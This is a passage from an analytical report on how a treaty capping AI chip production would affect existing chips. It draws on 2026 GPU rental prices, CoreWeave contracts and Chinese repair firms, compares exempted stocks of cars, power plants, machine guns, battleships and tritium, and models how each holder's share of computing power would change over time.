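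The main cause of the shortage was demand, especially from AI agents and programs that generate images and video. Supply problems made it worse. Memory prices were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then postponed or abandoned new clusters.

Several publishers have reported chip rents since March, but they measure different things. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that blends short-term and contract prices. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports hourly cloud rents from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares actual deals with advertised prices, and its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*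 (2026) has the latest figures.

| Date | H100 | H200 | B200 | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | | | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | | | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| Mid-2026 | $2.82 | | | Blend of short-term and contract prices | SemiAnalysis |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | | | Hourly cloud rent | 정 |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | Hourly cloud rent | 정 |
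| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | | | Deals by specialist AI cloud companies | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | | | Median of 36 advertised prices | EconoTimes |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | "Implied" rent | EconoTimes |

The September peak is probably weak evidence of the trend, since Ornn's price had moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within 30 days. Apart from that peak and the advertised prices, H100 rents have been between $2.69 and $2.95 since the middle of the year. If rents had kept falling by a third a year from $1.70, they would have been about $1.10 by the end of November.

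By a rough calculation, thirteen months of shortage would have added more than two years to an H100's economic life, even if rents started falling again at once. Suppose the chip costs 40 cents an hour to run and its rent falls by 35 per cent a year. Starting from $1.70 an hour in October 2025, the rent would stop covering running costs in early 2029. Starting from $2.95 in late November 2026, it would do so in mid-2031. The two prices are of different kinds, so the true gain could be somewhat smaller or larger.

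The shortage did not stop the H100 from becoming obsolete. In September, the H100 rented for about 11 per cent more than the B200 for the same amount of computing, after adjusting for the B200's 2.3 times higher speed. By late November, it rented for about 30 per cent less. Some of this change may come from comparing two publishers' figures. Still, customers who could get new chips seem to have been willing to pay a lot for them, while the H100's rent barely changed.

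At November's rents, an owner short of electricity would even have gained by scrapping working H100s and replacing them with B200s. The 700 watts that one H100 uses could run 0.7 of a B200, which would bring in $6.66 an hour. If a B200 cost $118,500, or 58 per cent more than in March, that share of the price, spread over five years, would come to $1.89 an hour. That would leave $4.77, compared with the H100's $2.95. The gain depends on being able to buy B200s, which a production cap would make harder.

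### CoreWeave's old chips

New contracts for old chips are better evidence than hourly rents, because the customer commits money for years knowing that better chips are on the way. CoreWeave has disclosed several such contracts. In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that the customer on the first of its contracts for more than 10,000 H100s to near expiry had renewed two quarters early, at a price within 5 per cent of the original. The renewal came around when one-year H100 rents were lowest, so the shortage cannot fully explain it. But CoreWeave did not disclose the price, and a customer that had originally negotiated a low rate would have had little reason not to renew at a similar one.

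CoreWeave's *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call* reports that its average H100 price in the last quarter of 2025 was within 10 per cent of its level at the start of the year, and that its average A100 price rose during 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the A100's rise as significant, although CoreWeave gave no figure. If these averages include contracts signed in earlier years, they would change slowly even if market prices moved quickly.

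In July 2026 CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25 per cent across its range. The following month, in the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, announced an A100 contract that extends into 2029 "at an attractive price". A chip that CoreWeave bought in 2022 would be seven years old by then, a year past the six-year useful life in the company's accounts. CoreWeave also uses chips that come off contract to run AI models itself and sells the output. Annualised sales from this business grew from $1 million to more than $100 million within months.

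These reports come from a company that has borrowed heavily to buy chips and needs investors to believe the chips last. Agrawal did not reveal how many A100s the contract covers or what they rent for, and he described the capacity up for renewal as "a very limited part of our fleet". He also made a weaker claim than Intrator, who put prices for older chips at or above their level of "years ago". Agrawal, answering an analyst, compared them with prices about a year earlier, and H100 rents had already fallen a long way by mid-2025.

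SemiAnalysis found the same pattern elsewhere, though it also helps to arrange such deals. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years before, and some signed for another four years. The largest AI developers renewed their H100 and H200 clusters even as they received much bigger new ones, and this kept the old chips off the rental market. Incumbents would have even more reason to do this under a cap, so a latecomer might find no old chips to rent or buy.

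### How far the shortage resembled a cap

The shortage came from demand growing faster than supply. Gerut (2026) reports in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity* that CoreWeave's backlog of signed contracts reached $104 billion. A treaty that capped chips might well restrict training too, and demand could then grow slowly or even fall. If demand were flat, a cap would therefore probably raise rents for old chips less than this shortage did.

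On the other hand, new chips kept arriving quickly during the shortage. CoreWeave more than tripled its active electricity capacity in the year to June 2026, and the computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled in a single quarter. Old chips held their value despite this competition. A halt to production would remove the competition, so in this respect a cap would support the value of old chips more than the shortage did.

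It is hard to tell which bias is larger. The evidence most strongly supports the narrower claim that rents for a chip several years old do not have to fall every year, even when a much better chip is on sale.

### China under export controls

The United States has required a licence to sell Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China since 2022, and for years it refused nearly all applications. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began case-by-case reviews of applications for chips with up to about the H200's performance. By late November, the US government was tightening controls on Chinese access again. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four countries in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies can rent chips that they cannot import.

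Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing restricted Nvidia chips, mostly H100s and A100s. One firm in Shenzhen repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and another about 200. They fixed fans, circuit boards and memory, and the second firm charged about a tenth of the chip's original price. The A100s were at most about five years old and the H100s less than three, but some chips had been running around the clock for years. Nvidia could not legally service them in China, so owners had to use these repair firms.

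Together, the two firms make about 8,400 repairs a year. Nobody has published the size of the fleet they serve, but this would be about 4 per cent of a fleet of 200,000 chips or 0.8 per cent of a fleet of a million. The figure counts chips that returned to service, so it does not show how many failed permanently. It does show that independent workshops can fix many faults that would otherwise end a chip's life.

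Such repairs are easily worth the money. If an H100 cost $30,000 new, a repair at a tenth of that costs $3,000. If the chip rents for $1.90 an hour and costs 40 cents an hour to run, the owner gets the money back in 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. In an open market with plenty of new chips, the owner might prefer to put the $3,000 towards a replacement.

The rent of $1.90 an hour is roughly what an H100 rented for in China in August 2026. SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* lists an H100 unit in Zhejiang province at 76,000 yuan a month on a one-year lease, and H200 units at 140,000. A "unit" is almost certainly a server with eight chips, because a single H100 would otherwise rent for about $15 an hour. At just under seven yuan to the dollar, each H100 rented for about $1.90 an hour and each H200 for about $3.50.

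If that offer was typical, old H100s were cheaper to rent in China than elsewhere, despite the export controls. SemiAnalysis had put one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 as early as March. Rents in China also seem to have risen less. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*, which relies on Chinese press reports, contrasts the 20–30 per cent rise with the 40 per cent that people in the market were quoting.

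This weakens the case for treating China as a model of a chip cap, because a real cap should have pushed rents there above the world price. Rents probably didn't rise that far because Chinese companies could use domestic chips, such as Huawei's, or rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Smuggling also brought in some of the newest hardware. EconoTimes reports on documents that link a Shanghai site to a rack of 72 GB300s, which secured a $14 million loan.

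Prices for restricted chips more than doubled on China's black market, according to a Financial Times report that IntuitionLabs' *data center gpu pricing 2026* cites via Reuters. The summary does not name the models, and smuggled chips carry a premium for legal risk, so the increase may have little to do with how long old chips remain useful.

China may become a better test if the United States stops Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The evidence would be rents for old H100s inside China, although new domestic chips would still be arriving. EconoTimes already links American limits to possible delays at two Chinese AI developers. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 model, expected in November 2026, might slip to 2027, and Moonshot's gap between releases could grow from six months to a year or more.

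### Why scarcity did not rescue the V100

A used V100 sold for $60 in March 2026, in the middle of the shortage. A100s, only one generation newer, were then earning more rent at CoreWeave than a year before, but used ones still sold for far less than they had when new.

The DumpsterCluster, which Cao and colleagues built from used V100s, helps explain the difference. With a 70-billion-parameter model and long prompts, each of its V100s processed about 12 tokens a second, compared with about 1,080 for each A100 they tested. At the going price of 88 cents per million tokens, a V100 would bring in 3.7 cents an hour and an A100 $3.42. If the V100 drew its rated 300 watts, it would use 3.6 cents of electricity an hour at American prices, leaving almost nothing for the server, the building and the staff.

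A price rise like that of 2026 would have made little difference. If the V100's income had risen by 38 per cent, as H100 contract prices did, it would have reached 5.2 cents an hour. After paying for electricity, the owner would have had about $140 a year per card, and only if customers kept the card busy all the time. The V100 does better with small models, but newer chips can run those too.

Market prices are consistent with this, though the evidence is thin. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, a comparison site, listed a V100 at 5.3 cents an hour in September 2026. However, it records only the lowest offer for each chip, which can be far from typical. For example, its cheapest H100, at 16 cents an hour, cost about a twentieth of the usual rent.

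Memory is a large part of the V100's problem. The version in the DumpsterCluster has 16 GB, so it takes at least nine of them to hold only the 70-billion-parameter model's parameters, compared with two 80 GB A100s. The V100 also has no built-in support for bfloat16, the number format that developers now use for most large models, and Nvidia's current software no longer supports the chip. Rental prices suggest that customers care a lot about memory. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but calculates no faster, and by late November it rented for 2.3 times as much.

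In 2026, scarcity kept a six-year-old design worth using, but not the nine-year-old V100. Models had outgrown the V100's memory, and newer chips had driven down the price of computing. A cap would slow the fall in prices and perhaps the growth in models' memory needs, so these cases don't establish a general lifespan of about eight years. A severe enough shortage could make even V100s worth using again. If the price of tokens tripled, each card in the example would earn about 7.6 cents an hour after electricity, or $670 a year, more than ten times its resale price.

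Most of the chips that a treaty would exempt today are H100s or newer, with at least 80 GB of memory. In memory, they are closer to the A100s that CoreWeave has rented out until 2029 than to V100s. If models stopped growing when the cap began, these chips could run the best available models until they broke. But if developers kept building models that needed more memory, the oldest of these chips could become nearly worthless while they still worked, as the V100 did.

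## What happened when other existing stocks were exempted from a limit?

Exemptions for existing cars, power plants, machine guns and battleships kept old equipment valuable or in service for years, sometimes decades. Owners could repair what they had, and the rules made new equipment expensive, scarce or illegal. Tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear warheads, is different because nobody can stop it decaying. In 1988 a group of arms-control advocates hoped this decay would force the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their arsenals, but the United States reused tritium from retired warheads and later made more. AI chips are probably closer to the cars, power plants and weapons than to tritium, since chips in the best-documented fleets have failed more slowly than tritium decays.

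### Cars and the Gruenspecht effect

American limits on exhaust fumes apply mainly to new cars, and owners may keep driving older ones built to looser standards. In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht argued that tightening the limits can therefore increase pollution for several years. Stricter standards make new cars more expensive, so some people buy used cars instead. This raises the value of used cars, so owners scrap fewer of them. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect.

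The Harvard economist Robert Stavins describes Gruenspecht's work in a review of rules that treat old and new equipment differently, *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2005). In Gruenspecht's model, the owner of a broken car scraps it if

P − S < C,

where P is what the car would sell for in working order, S is its scrap value and C is the cost of repairing it. Suppose a car would sell for $3,000 if it worked, is worth $500 as scrap and needs a $2,700 repair. The repair would add only $2,500 to its value, so the owner scraps it. If dearer new cars push the price of used ones up by 10 per cent, the repair adds $2,800 and the car goes back on the road.

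Gruenspecht applied the model to the standards for 1981 cars and estimated that they would reduce new-car sales by 2 to 5 per cent over five years. As a result, carbon monoxide emissions over the first four years would be about 1 per cent higher than without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2 per cent higher. Nitrogen oxides would fall from the start. By 1990, with more of the old cars gone, carbon monoxide would be 4.5 per cent lower and hydrocarbons 15 per cent lower. He also found that paying owners $250 to scrap each 15-year-old car would work better than the standards.

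Economists first measured how strongly scrapping responds to used-car prices three decades later. In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015) used changes in the price of petrol, which affect a car's value but not the cost of repairing it. When petrol becomes more expensive, cars that use a lot of it lose value relative to economical ones. They found that a 10 per cent rise in a used car's value reduces its scrap rate by about 7 per cent, for example from 10 per cent a year to 9.3.

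Jacobsen and van Benthem then modelled a tightening of American fuel-economy rules, which also apply only to new cars. In their main case, the change raised new-car prices by $505 a year and used-car prices by about $103. People therefore kept old cars for longer, which wiped out 12.5 per cent of the expected fuel savings by 2025. With smaller increases in the standard, the loss was 14 to 16 per cent.

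A chip cap would probably have a larger effect, since it could raise the value of old chips by far more than these rules raised the value of old cars. But a failed processor usually can't be repaired, whereas a garage can fix almost anything in a car. New cars also stayed on sale, so the exempted cars eventually disappeared. In the registration records that Jacobsen and van Benthem used, owners scrapped 1.6 per cent of two-year-old cars a year and 14.4 per cent of nineteen-year-old ones. At the rates they report for each age, about half of new cars would be scrapped by age sixteen and more than two-thirds by nineteen.

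The rising age of American cars is weak evidence by itself for the Gruenspecht effect. Dill's *Scrapping Old Cars* attributes the slower turnover partly to better-made cars and partly to households that keep an old car as a spare. Exempting old cars has still done harm, though. According to Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, new American cars now emit over 99 per cent less pollution per mile than they did when standards began in 1967, but the standards still do too little to get old cars scrapped.

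### Power plants that stayed old

The American Clean Air Act has required new power plants to meet strict emission standards since the 1970s, under a programme called New Source Review. Existing plants were exempt unless their owners modified them in a way that increased emissions. Supporters of the law expected old plants to retire and cleaner ones to replace them.

Many owners kept the old plants going instead. Stavins reviews one study in which Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found that environmental regulation increased the age of power plants by more than 22 per cent between 1969 and 1983, and another in which Maloney and Brady concluded that the delay in retiring plants had harmed the environment. When demand was low, companies also kept the old plants at full capacity and cut output at new coal plants, because the new ones had to use scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide but are expensive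 to operate.

The 22 per cent covers environmental regulation in general, so it cannot all be due to the exemption. Nelson and colleagues also found that a plant's age mostly had no significant effect on its emissions. Stavins suggests this was because new coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s. Grandfathered chips would benefit in the same way if a treaty stopped chip designs from improving.

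Stavins uses a simple model to explain the delay. An owner runs a machine until its yearly upkeep equals its yearly revenue, and competition pushes revenue down until a new machine only just pays for itself. If upkeep starts at zero and rises by c dollars each year, a new machine costs M dollars and interest is ignored, the machine's life in years is

T = √(2M/c).

For a $40,000 chip whose upkeep rises by $1,000 a year, T is 8.9 years. If a regulation doubled the cost of a new chip, T would be 12.6 years. More expensive replacements therefore lengthen the life of old equipment, but less than proportionately. The formula would no longer apply under a complete halt, because nobody could bring revenue down by entering the market with a new chip.

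The rule on modifications also caused problems. Plants could do routine maintenance but could lose their exemption for a major upgrade, and the line between the two was unclear. In 1999 the government began legal action against several electricity companies, accusing them of passing off major upgrades as maintenance. Stavins argues that the uncertainty discouraged owners from making old plants more efficient, and sometimes from maintaining them properly. A chip treaty would face the same problem with repairs. If moving an old processor to a new circuit board ended its exemption, owners would have good reason to call the work maintenance, and inspectors would have to decide whether it was.

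Companies that already own plants also tend to like rules that exempt existing plants, because strict standards for new plants keep competitors out. Owners of existing AI chips would have a similar reason to support a treaty cap on production and oppose an expiry date for their own chips.

Congress avoided this problem for sulphur dioxide in 1990 by capping total emissions and requiring plants of any age to hold tradable allowances for what they emitted. Running an old plant then used up allowances that its owner could otherwise sell. The closest equivalent for chips would be a stock cap that counted old chips as well as new ones.

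### A fixed pool of machine guns

The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 banned American civilians from owning newly made machine guns. Guns lawfully registered by 19 May 1986 remained legal, and in most states their owners may sell them to other civilians who pass a federal check. The police and the armed forces can still buy new ones.

The civilian pool contains fewer than 200,000 guns and can only shrink, yet it has lasted for forty years. A machine gun wears out slowly, and its owner can replace the barrel, the bolt and the springs. The only part the owner cannot legally replace is the receiver, the registered frame that holds the other parts, but the owner can have it repaired.

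Scarcity made the guns far more valuable. An M16-type rifle that cost roughly $1,000 in the mid-1980s now commonly sells for $30,000 or more, an increase of about 9 per cent a year. Consumer prices have about tripled since then, so the rifle's real value has risen about tenfold. These are rough figures from dealers and auctions. Part of the increase reflects demand from collectors, who may value a gun because it is old and rare.

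This is the closest precedent for a complete halt to chip production with no restrictions on resale. Newcomers can still enter the market, but they have to buy from existing owners at the owners' price. The comparison fails on how long the items stay useful. A 1980s rifle does almost everything a new one does, and it doesn't depend on software support that a company could end. A chip is also worth running only if its output is worth more than the electricity it uses, whereas a collector's gun costs almost nothing to keep in a safe.

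### Battleships and a ranking fixed by treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 applied to the five strongest naval powers after the First World War. It required them to scrap many large warships and named the ones each could keep: 18 American, 22 British and 10 each for Japan, France and Italy. It also limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that each country could have once it had replaced its old ones. The next table compares these limits with the tonnage each country kept, using the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The American and British figures allow for two new ships that each could complete in exchange for scrapping older ones.

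| Country | Tonnage kept | Limit after replacement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,850 | 525,000 | −0.2% |
| British Empire | 558,950 | 525,000 | −6% |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | +5% |
| France (metric tons) | 221,170 | 177,800 | −20% |
| Italy (metric tons) | 182,800 | 177,800 | −3% |

A country could replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion, and could start building the new one after seventeen. It had to begin disarming the old ship by the time the new one was finished. It could replace a ship lost by accident at once. Ageing gave Japan no chance to catch up with the United States, because replacement would only have raised its tonnage from 57 per cent of the American total to 60 per cent, the ratio agreed in Washington.

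Japan could not raise its rank by buying warships either, because the treaty banned their sale or gift to foreign navies. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of Japan's delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, still saw a benefit in the treaty, because the Americans would also have to reduce their fleet, making it less of a threat. A country with few chips might accept a lower rank in a chip treaty for the same reason, if it expected to fall further behind without one.

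The negotiators also tried to stop countries from turning old ships into better ones. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. Owners could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an existing ship, but with a few exceptions they could not change its side armour or main guns. A chip treaty could do the equivalent by counting capacity in H100-equivalents and restricting upgrades.

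Most construction stopped for longer than the Washington treaty first required. That treaty banned new capital ships for ten years from November 1921, with exceptions for Britain, France and Italy. Article 1 of the 1930 London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, then banned replacements from 1931 to 1936. A ship completed in 1912 reached the replacement age in 1932, but its owner could not begin a successor until 1937. One such ship, the American battleship Arkansas, was still in service in June 1944, when it shelled German positions in Normandy.

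A later London treaty, signed in 1936 and reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, also changed the official lifespan, counting capital ships as over-age only after 26 years. Parties to a chip treaty could renegotiate its age limit in the same way. The ranking ended because Japan withdrew. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the Washington limits expired at the end of 1936, when most of the exempted ships were still afloat.

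A chip treaty could copy this arrangement by giving each country a quota and letting it replace its own retired chips. But chips are much harder to count than battleships, and most AI chips belong to companies, whereas battleships belonged to governments, which could order their navies to scrap them.

### Tritium's built-in deadline

Nearly all modern nuclear warheads contain a few grams of tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of the explosion. Half of any quantity of it decays in 12.3 years, a loss of about 5.5 per cent a year. If N₀ is the amount at the start, the amount left after t years is

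N = N₀ × 2^(−t/12.3).

Without new supplies, a country would have 75 per cent of its tritium left after five years, 57 per cent after ten and 24 per cent after twenty-five. A warhead short of tritium becomes much weaker. In a 2020 commentary for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Robert Kelley gives the example of Britain's Trident warhead, which has a yield of about 100 kilotons. Without tritium, its first stage alone would produce only 0.3 kilotons.

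By 1988, safety problems had shut down all the American reactors that made tritium for weapons. J. Carson Mark, a former head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, saw an opportunity for arms control, and he and several colleagues proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union agree to stop making tritium. According to Smith (1989), *Groups Urge Nuclear Arms Control By Limiting Production of Materials*, Mark argued that tritium's decay would create a "built-in deadline" for negotiated cuts. One group estimated that the two countries would have to eliminate up to half of their 25,000 warheads. The 25,000 figure must cover only part of their arsenals, since the United States alone had about 22,000 warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs*.

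The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and the Federation of American Scientists supported a ban on making plutonium but opposed Mark's proposal because it might affect the two sides unequally. Weapons scientists warned that a country could design warheads that needed little or no tritium, or secretly make tritium in civilian reactors. Linton Brooks of the National Security Council called the idea "a technical solution to a political problem". Also, only one side had closed its reactors. A Los Angeles Times article (1989) argued that if tritium ran short without matching Soviet cuts, the United States would be disarming unilaterally.

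No such treaty followed. American production stopped anyway, but the deadline kept getting later because the United States was retiring warheads for other reasons and could reuse their tritium. Mark himself told Congress that there was no imminent crisis, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Halting Supply of Nuclear Materials*. In the NRDC analysis *Awash in Tritium*, Cochran, Paine and Norris (1991) calculated that the country could maintain about 12,000 warheads until 2000 without making more tritium. If it cut the arsenal to 4,000 by 2010, it would not need to make more until 2014.

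A simple decay calculation gives almost the same answer for 2000. Cochran and colleagues put the American stockpile at 23,400 warheads in 1987. If the tritium available when production ended in 1988 was just enough for that many, twelve years of decay would have left enough for about 11,900. The planned cuts almost exactly matched the rate of decay, so for more than a decade the loss of tritium barely limited the arsenal.

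The United States then started making tritium again. *Quenching the Nuclear Stockpile's Thirst for Tritium* (Beldio 2026) describes how the government put lithium rods into the reactors of Watts Bar, a civilian power station in Tennessee. The first harvest, in 2007, was 223 grams. By spring 2025, engineers expected about 3,400 grams from an 18-month cycle of the station's two reactors, and they think 5,800 grams is possible. Beldio is one of the officials responsible for the programme and argues for expanding it.

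At 3,400 grams every 18 months, the tritium stock would level off at about 40 kilograms, where yearly production equals yearly decay. Cochran and colleagues estimated that an ordinary warhead contained about 4 grams on average, so that stock could supply roughly 10,000 warheads. The true number is probably lower, since some tritium is always in processing and newer warheads may contain more, but the supply is enough to keep a large arsenal working indefinitely.

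In a SIPRI commentary, Kelley revived the idea of a tritium treaty and contrasted it with proposals to stop making plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Those two materials last for thousands of years, so ending their production would barely reduce existing stockpiles. Ending tritium production would remove 75 per cent of the weapons that depend on it within about 25 years. Countries would move their remaining tritium into the warheads they considered most important, much as data-centre owners could use parts from failed machines to keep others running.

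### Which precedent fits chips best

| Stock | How quickly it disappears | What owners can repair | New supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1.6% a year at age two, 14.4% at nineteen | Almost everything | Available at a higher price |
| Power plants | Over decades | Most things, but upgrades can end the exemption | Available at a higher price |
| Machine guns | Very slowly | Everything but a ruined receiver | None for civilians |
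| Battleships | When the treaty allows a successor | Most things, with limits on rebuilding | Only to replace a country's own ships |
| Tritium | 5.5% a year | Nothing | US production stopped in 1988 and later resumed |
| AI chips | About 0.5% to 4% a year in well-documented fleets | Boards, fans and sometimes memory | Depends on the treaty |

Even the Titan supercomputer's chips, which failed at a rate of 4 per cent a year, disappeared more slowly than tritium decays. At that rate, a fleet would take 17 years to halve. Chips might eventually disappear faster than tritium, because their failure rate could rise with age, as the scrap rate of cars does. But a careful owner can delay some chip failures, which is impossible with radioactive decay.

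The best precedent depends on the limit. If a treaty halted production but allowed free resale, the chip market would resemble the one for machine guns, and old chips would become more expensive for as long as they were useful. If it allowed new chips but made them costly, for example by selling permits, owners would keep old chips longer but gradually replace them, much as happened with cars and power plants. If it let each country replace only its own retired chips, it would work like the Washington Naval Treaty, and countries would keep their ranking even if every original chip wore out.

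Negotiators could also make exempted capacity shrink at the rate tritium decays, by requiring every holder to retire 5.5 per cent of what remains each year. Half would be gone after about twelve years, however well the owners maintained it. A holder that began with ten times as much as a rival would keep that ratio, so the rival could catch up only by getting a larger share of the new chips.

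## How would each holder's share of the chips change over time?

Ageing alone would not help a latecomer catch up. If two holders' chips fail at the same rate and neither gets new ones, both stocks shrink but each holder's share stays the same. The shares even out only if the latecomer gets a larger share of the new chips than it had of the old ones. Even then, the change is slow if chips last a long time. If 1 per cent of chips failed each year and the two holders split the replacements equally, the incumbent's lead would take about 69 years to halve.

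### How old the world's chips are

By the end of 2025, the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the chips' combined computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip was roughly as powerful as an H100. If new chips take about three months to install, perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025.

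Much of this hardware was very new. The figures in Voronoi's *Ranked* add up to 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025, more than a fifth of everything sold by the end of that year. If sales of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers sold another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all previous years combined, bringing the total to about 42 million.

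*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies a slightly higher total, of about 44 million H100-equivalents. It reports that the largest data centres had about 12 million in July 2026, or 27 per cent of the world's working capacity. But the 12 million seems to include sites still under construction, so the true total was probably lower.

A simple model in which every chip lasts exactly six years reproduces Zeoli's figure of 61 per cent for the share of young chips in a fleet growing by 50 per cent a year. For every 100 chips owners bought in the latest year, they bought 67 the year before, and 44, 30, 20 and 13 in the four years before that. The latest two years account for 167 of the 274 chips, or 61 per cent. If production then stopped, few chips would retire at first, because the oldest groups are the smallest.

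| | Purchases grow 50% a year | Purchases grow 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Under two years old at the halt | 61% | 84% |
| Gone two years after the halt | 12% | 2% |
| Gone after four years | 39% | 16% |
| Gone after five years | 63% | 40% |
| Gone after six years | 100% | 100% |

The first column roughly describes the number of chips and the second their computing power. According to Epoch AI, performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. At that rate, if the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips sold must grow about 56 per cent a year. AI 2027's older forecast of chip production assumed a similar figure, 65 per cent.

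In this model, more than half of the original computing power would still be working five years after a halt, and all of that would fail during the sixth year. Real chips would not all fail at exactly six years old. Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years, but the failure records of large fleets suggest that many chips would work for longer. If chips lasted exactly three years and purchases grew by 50 per cent a year, 53 per cent would be gone after two years and all of them after three.

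### Amounts and shares

A holder's computing power and its share of the total can move in opposite directions. Chinese companies' holdings rose from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures that the newsletter post *Weekly* quotes. Yet their share of the world's computing power fell to just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

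China's share is larger in data that track chips by country instead of by owner. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Smuggling may explain part of the difference, because the 5 per cent share by owner excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Adding these would raise the Chinese total to about 1.8 million, or 9 per cent of the world total.

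A treaty would start with some doubt about who held which chips. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that researchers could trace 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips to a named company. They attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

The United States has about 88 per cent of the combined American and Chinese computing power. The scenarios below round this to 90 units for an incumbent and 10 for a latecomer, where a unit is 1 per cent of the two holders' original computing power.

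If both stocks halved, to 45 and 5 units, the incumbent's share would still be 90 per cent. Its lead in units would halve, from 80 to 40, which would reduce its lead in the number of users it could serve. But its lead in time would double. A training run that used to take the incumbent one month and the latecomer nine months would take them two months and eighteen months, so the incumbent would finish sixteen months ahead instead of eight. A shrinking stock slows both holders down, which may be the treaty's purpose, but it doesn't help the latecomer catch up.

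### No new chips

Suppose a treaty halts production and chips fail at 4 per cent a year, the rate on the Titan supercomputer. After ten years, the incumbent has 60 of its 90 units left and the latecomer has 6.6 of its 10. The total has fallen by a third, but the incumbent's share is still 90 per cent.

The shares change only if one holder's chips fail faster than the other's. The difference would have to be large to help the latecomer much. If the incumbent's annual failure rate were five percentage points higher than the latecomer's, the two would hold equal shares after about 44 years.

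If a latecomer's chips were older than the incumbent's, its share would shrink. If the incumbent's purchases had been growing by 50 per cent a year while the latecomer bought the same number each year, and all chips lasted exactly six years, the incumbent would lose 39 per cent of its stock in the first four years and the latecomer 67 per cent. The incumbent would then have 54.8 units and the latecomer 3.3, which would raise the incumbent's share from 90 to 94 per cent.

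This effect would probably be small for China. Assuming its companies had retired no chips, about 79 per cent of their holdings were under two years old at the end of 2025, because those holdings grew so fast in 2024 and 2025. That is only a little below the model's 84 per cent for the whole world. The effect could reverse if the newest chips proved less durable than older ones.

A shared defect could change the shares more suddenly. If a faulty part disabled half of the incumbent's chips and none of the latecomer's, the incumbent would have 45 units to the latecomer's 10. Despite this severe loss, the incumbent would still hold 82 per cent of the total, more than four times the latecomer's share.

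### Each holder replaces its own losses

If each holder may replace exactly the capacity it loses, the stocks stay at 90 and 10 for as long as the rule lasts. The failure rate changes the cost of replacement but not the shares. At 4 per cent a year, the incumbent has to buy 3.6 units a year and the latecomer 0.4. At 1 per cent, both would spend less.

This result depends on counting computing power. If the rule counted chips, a holder could replace each broken chip with a better one, so frequent failures would become an advantage. For example, suppose every replacement is 2.3 times as powerful as the original, like a B200 compared with an H100, and that 1 per cent of the incumbent's original chips and 4 per cent of the latecomer's fail each year. After ten years, the incumbent has replaced 10 per cent of its original chips and has about 101 units, while the latecomer has replaced 34 per cent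 and has 14.4. The incumbent's share has fallen slightly, to 88 per cent. Both holders would also have a good reason to report working chips as broken.

### The holders split the replacements equally

A treaty could instead keep the total at 100 units and give each holder half of the replacements. If 4 per cent of chips fail in the first year, the incumbent loses 3.6 units and the latecomer loses 0.4. Each receives 2 units, so the incumbent ends the year with 88.4 and the latecomer with 11.6.

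If d is the annual replacement rate and I is the incumbent's stock, the incumbent loses dI units a year and receives 50d. Its stock therefore changes each year by

50d − dI = −d(I − 50).

The distance between the incumbent's stock and 50 units shrinks at the rate d. It starts at 40, so after t years the incumbent holds

I(t) = 50 + 40e^(−dt).

The latecomer holds the remaining 50 − 40e^(−dt). The gap between them is 80e^(−dt), which halves every ln(2)/d years.

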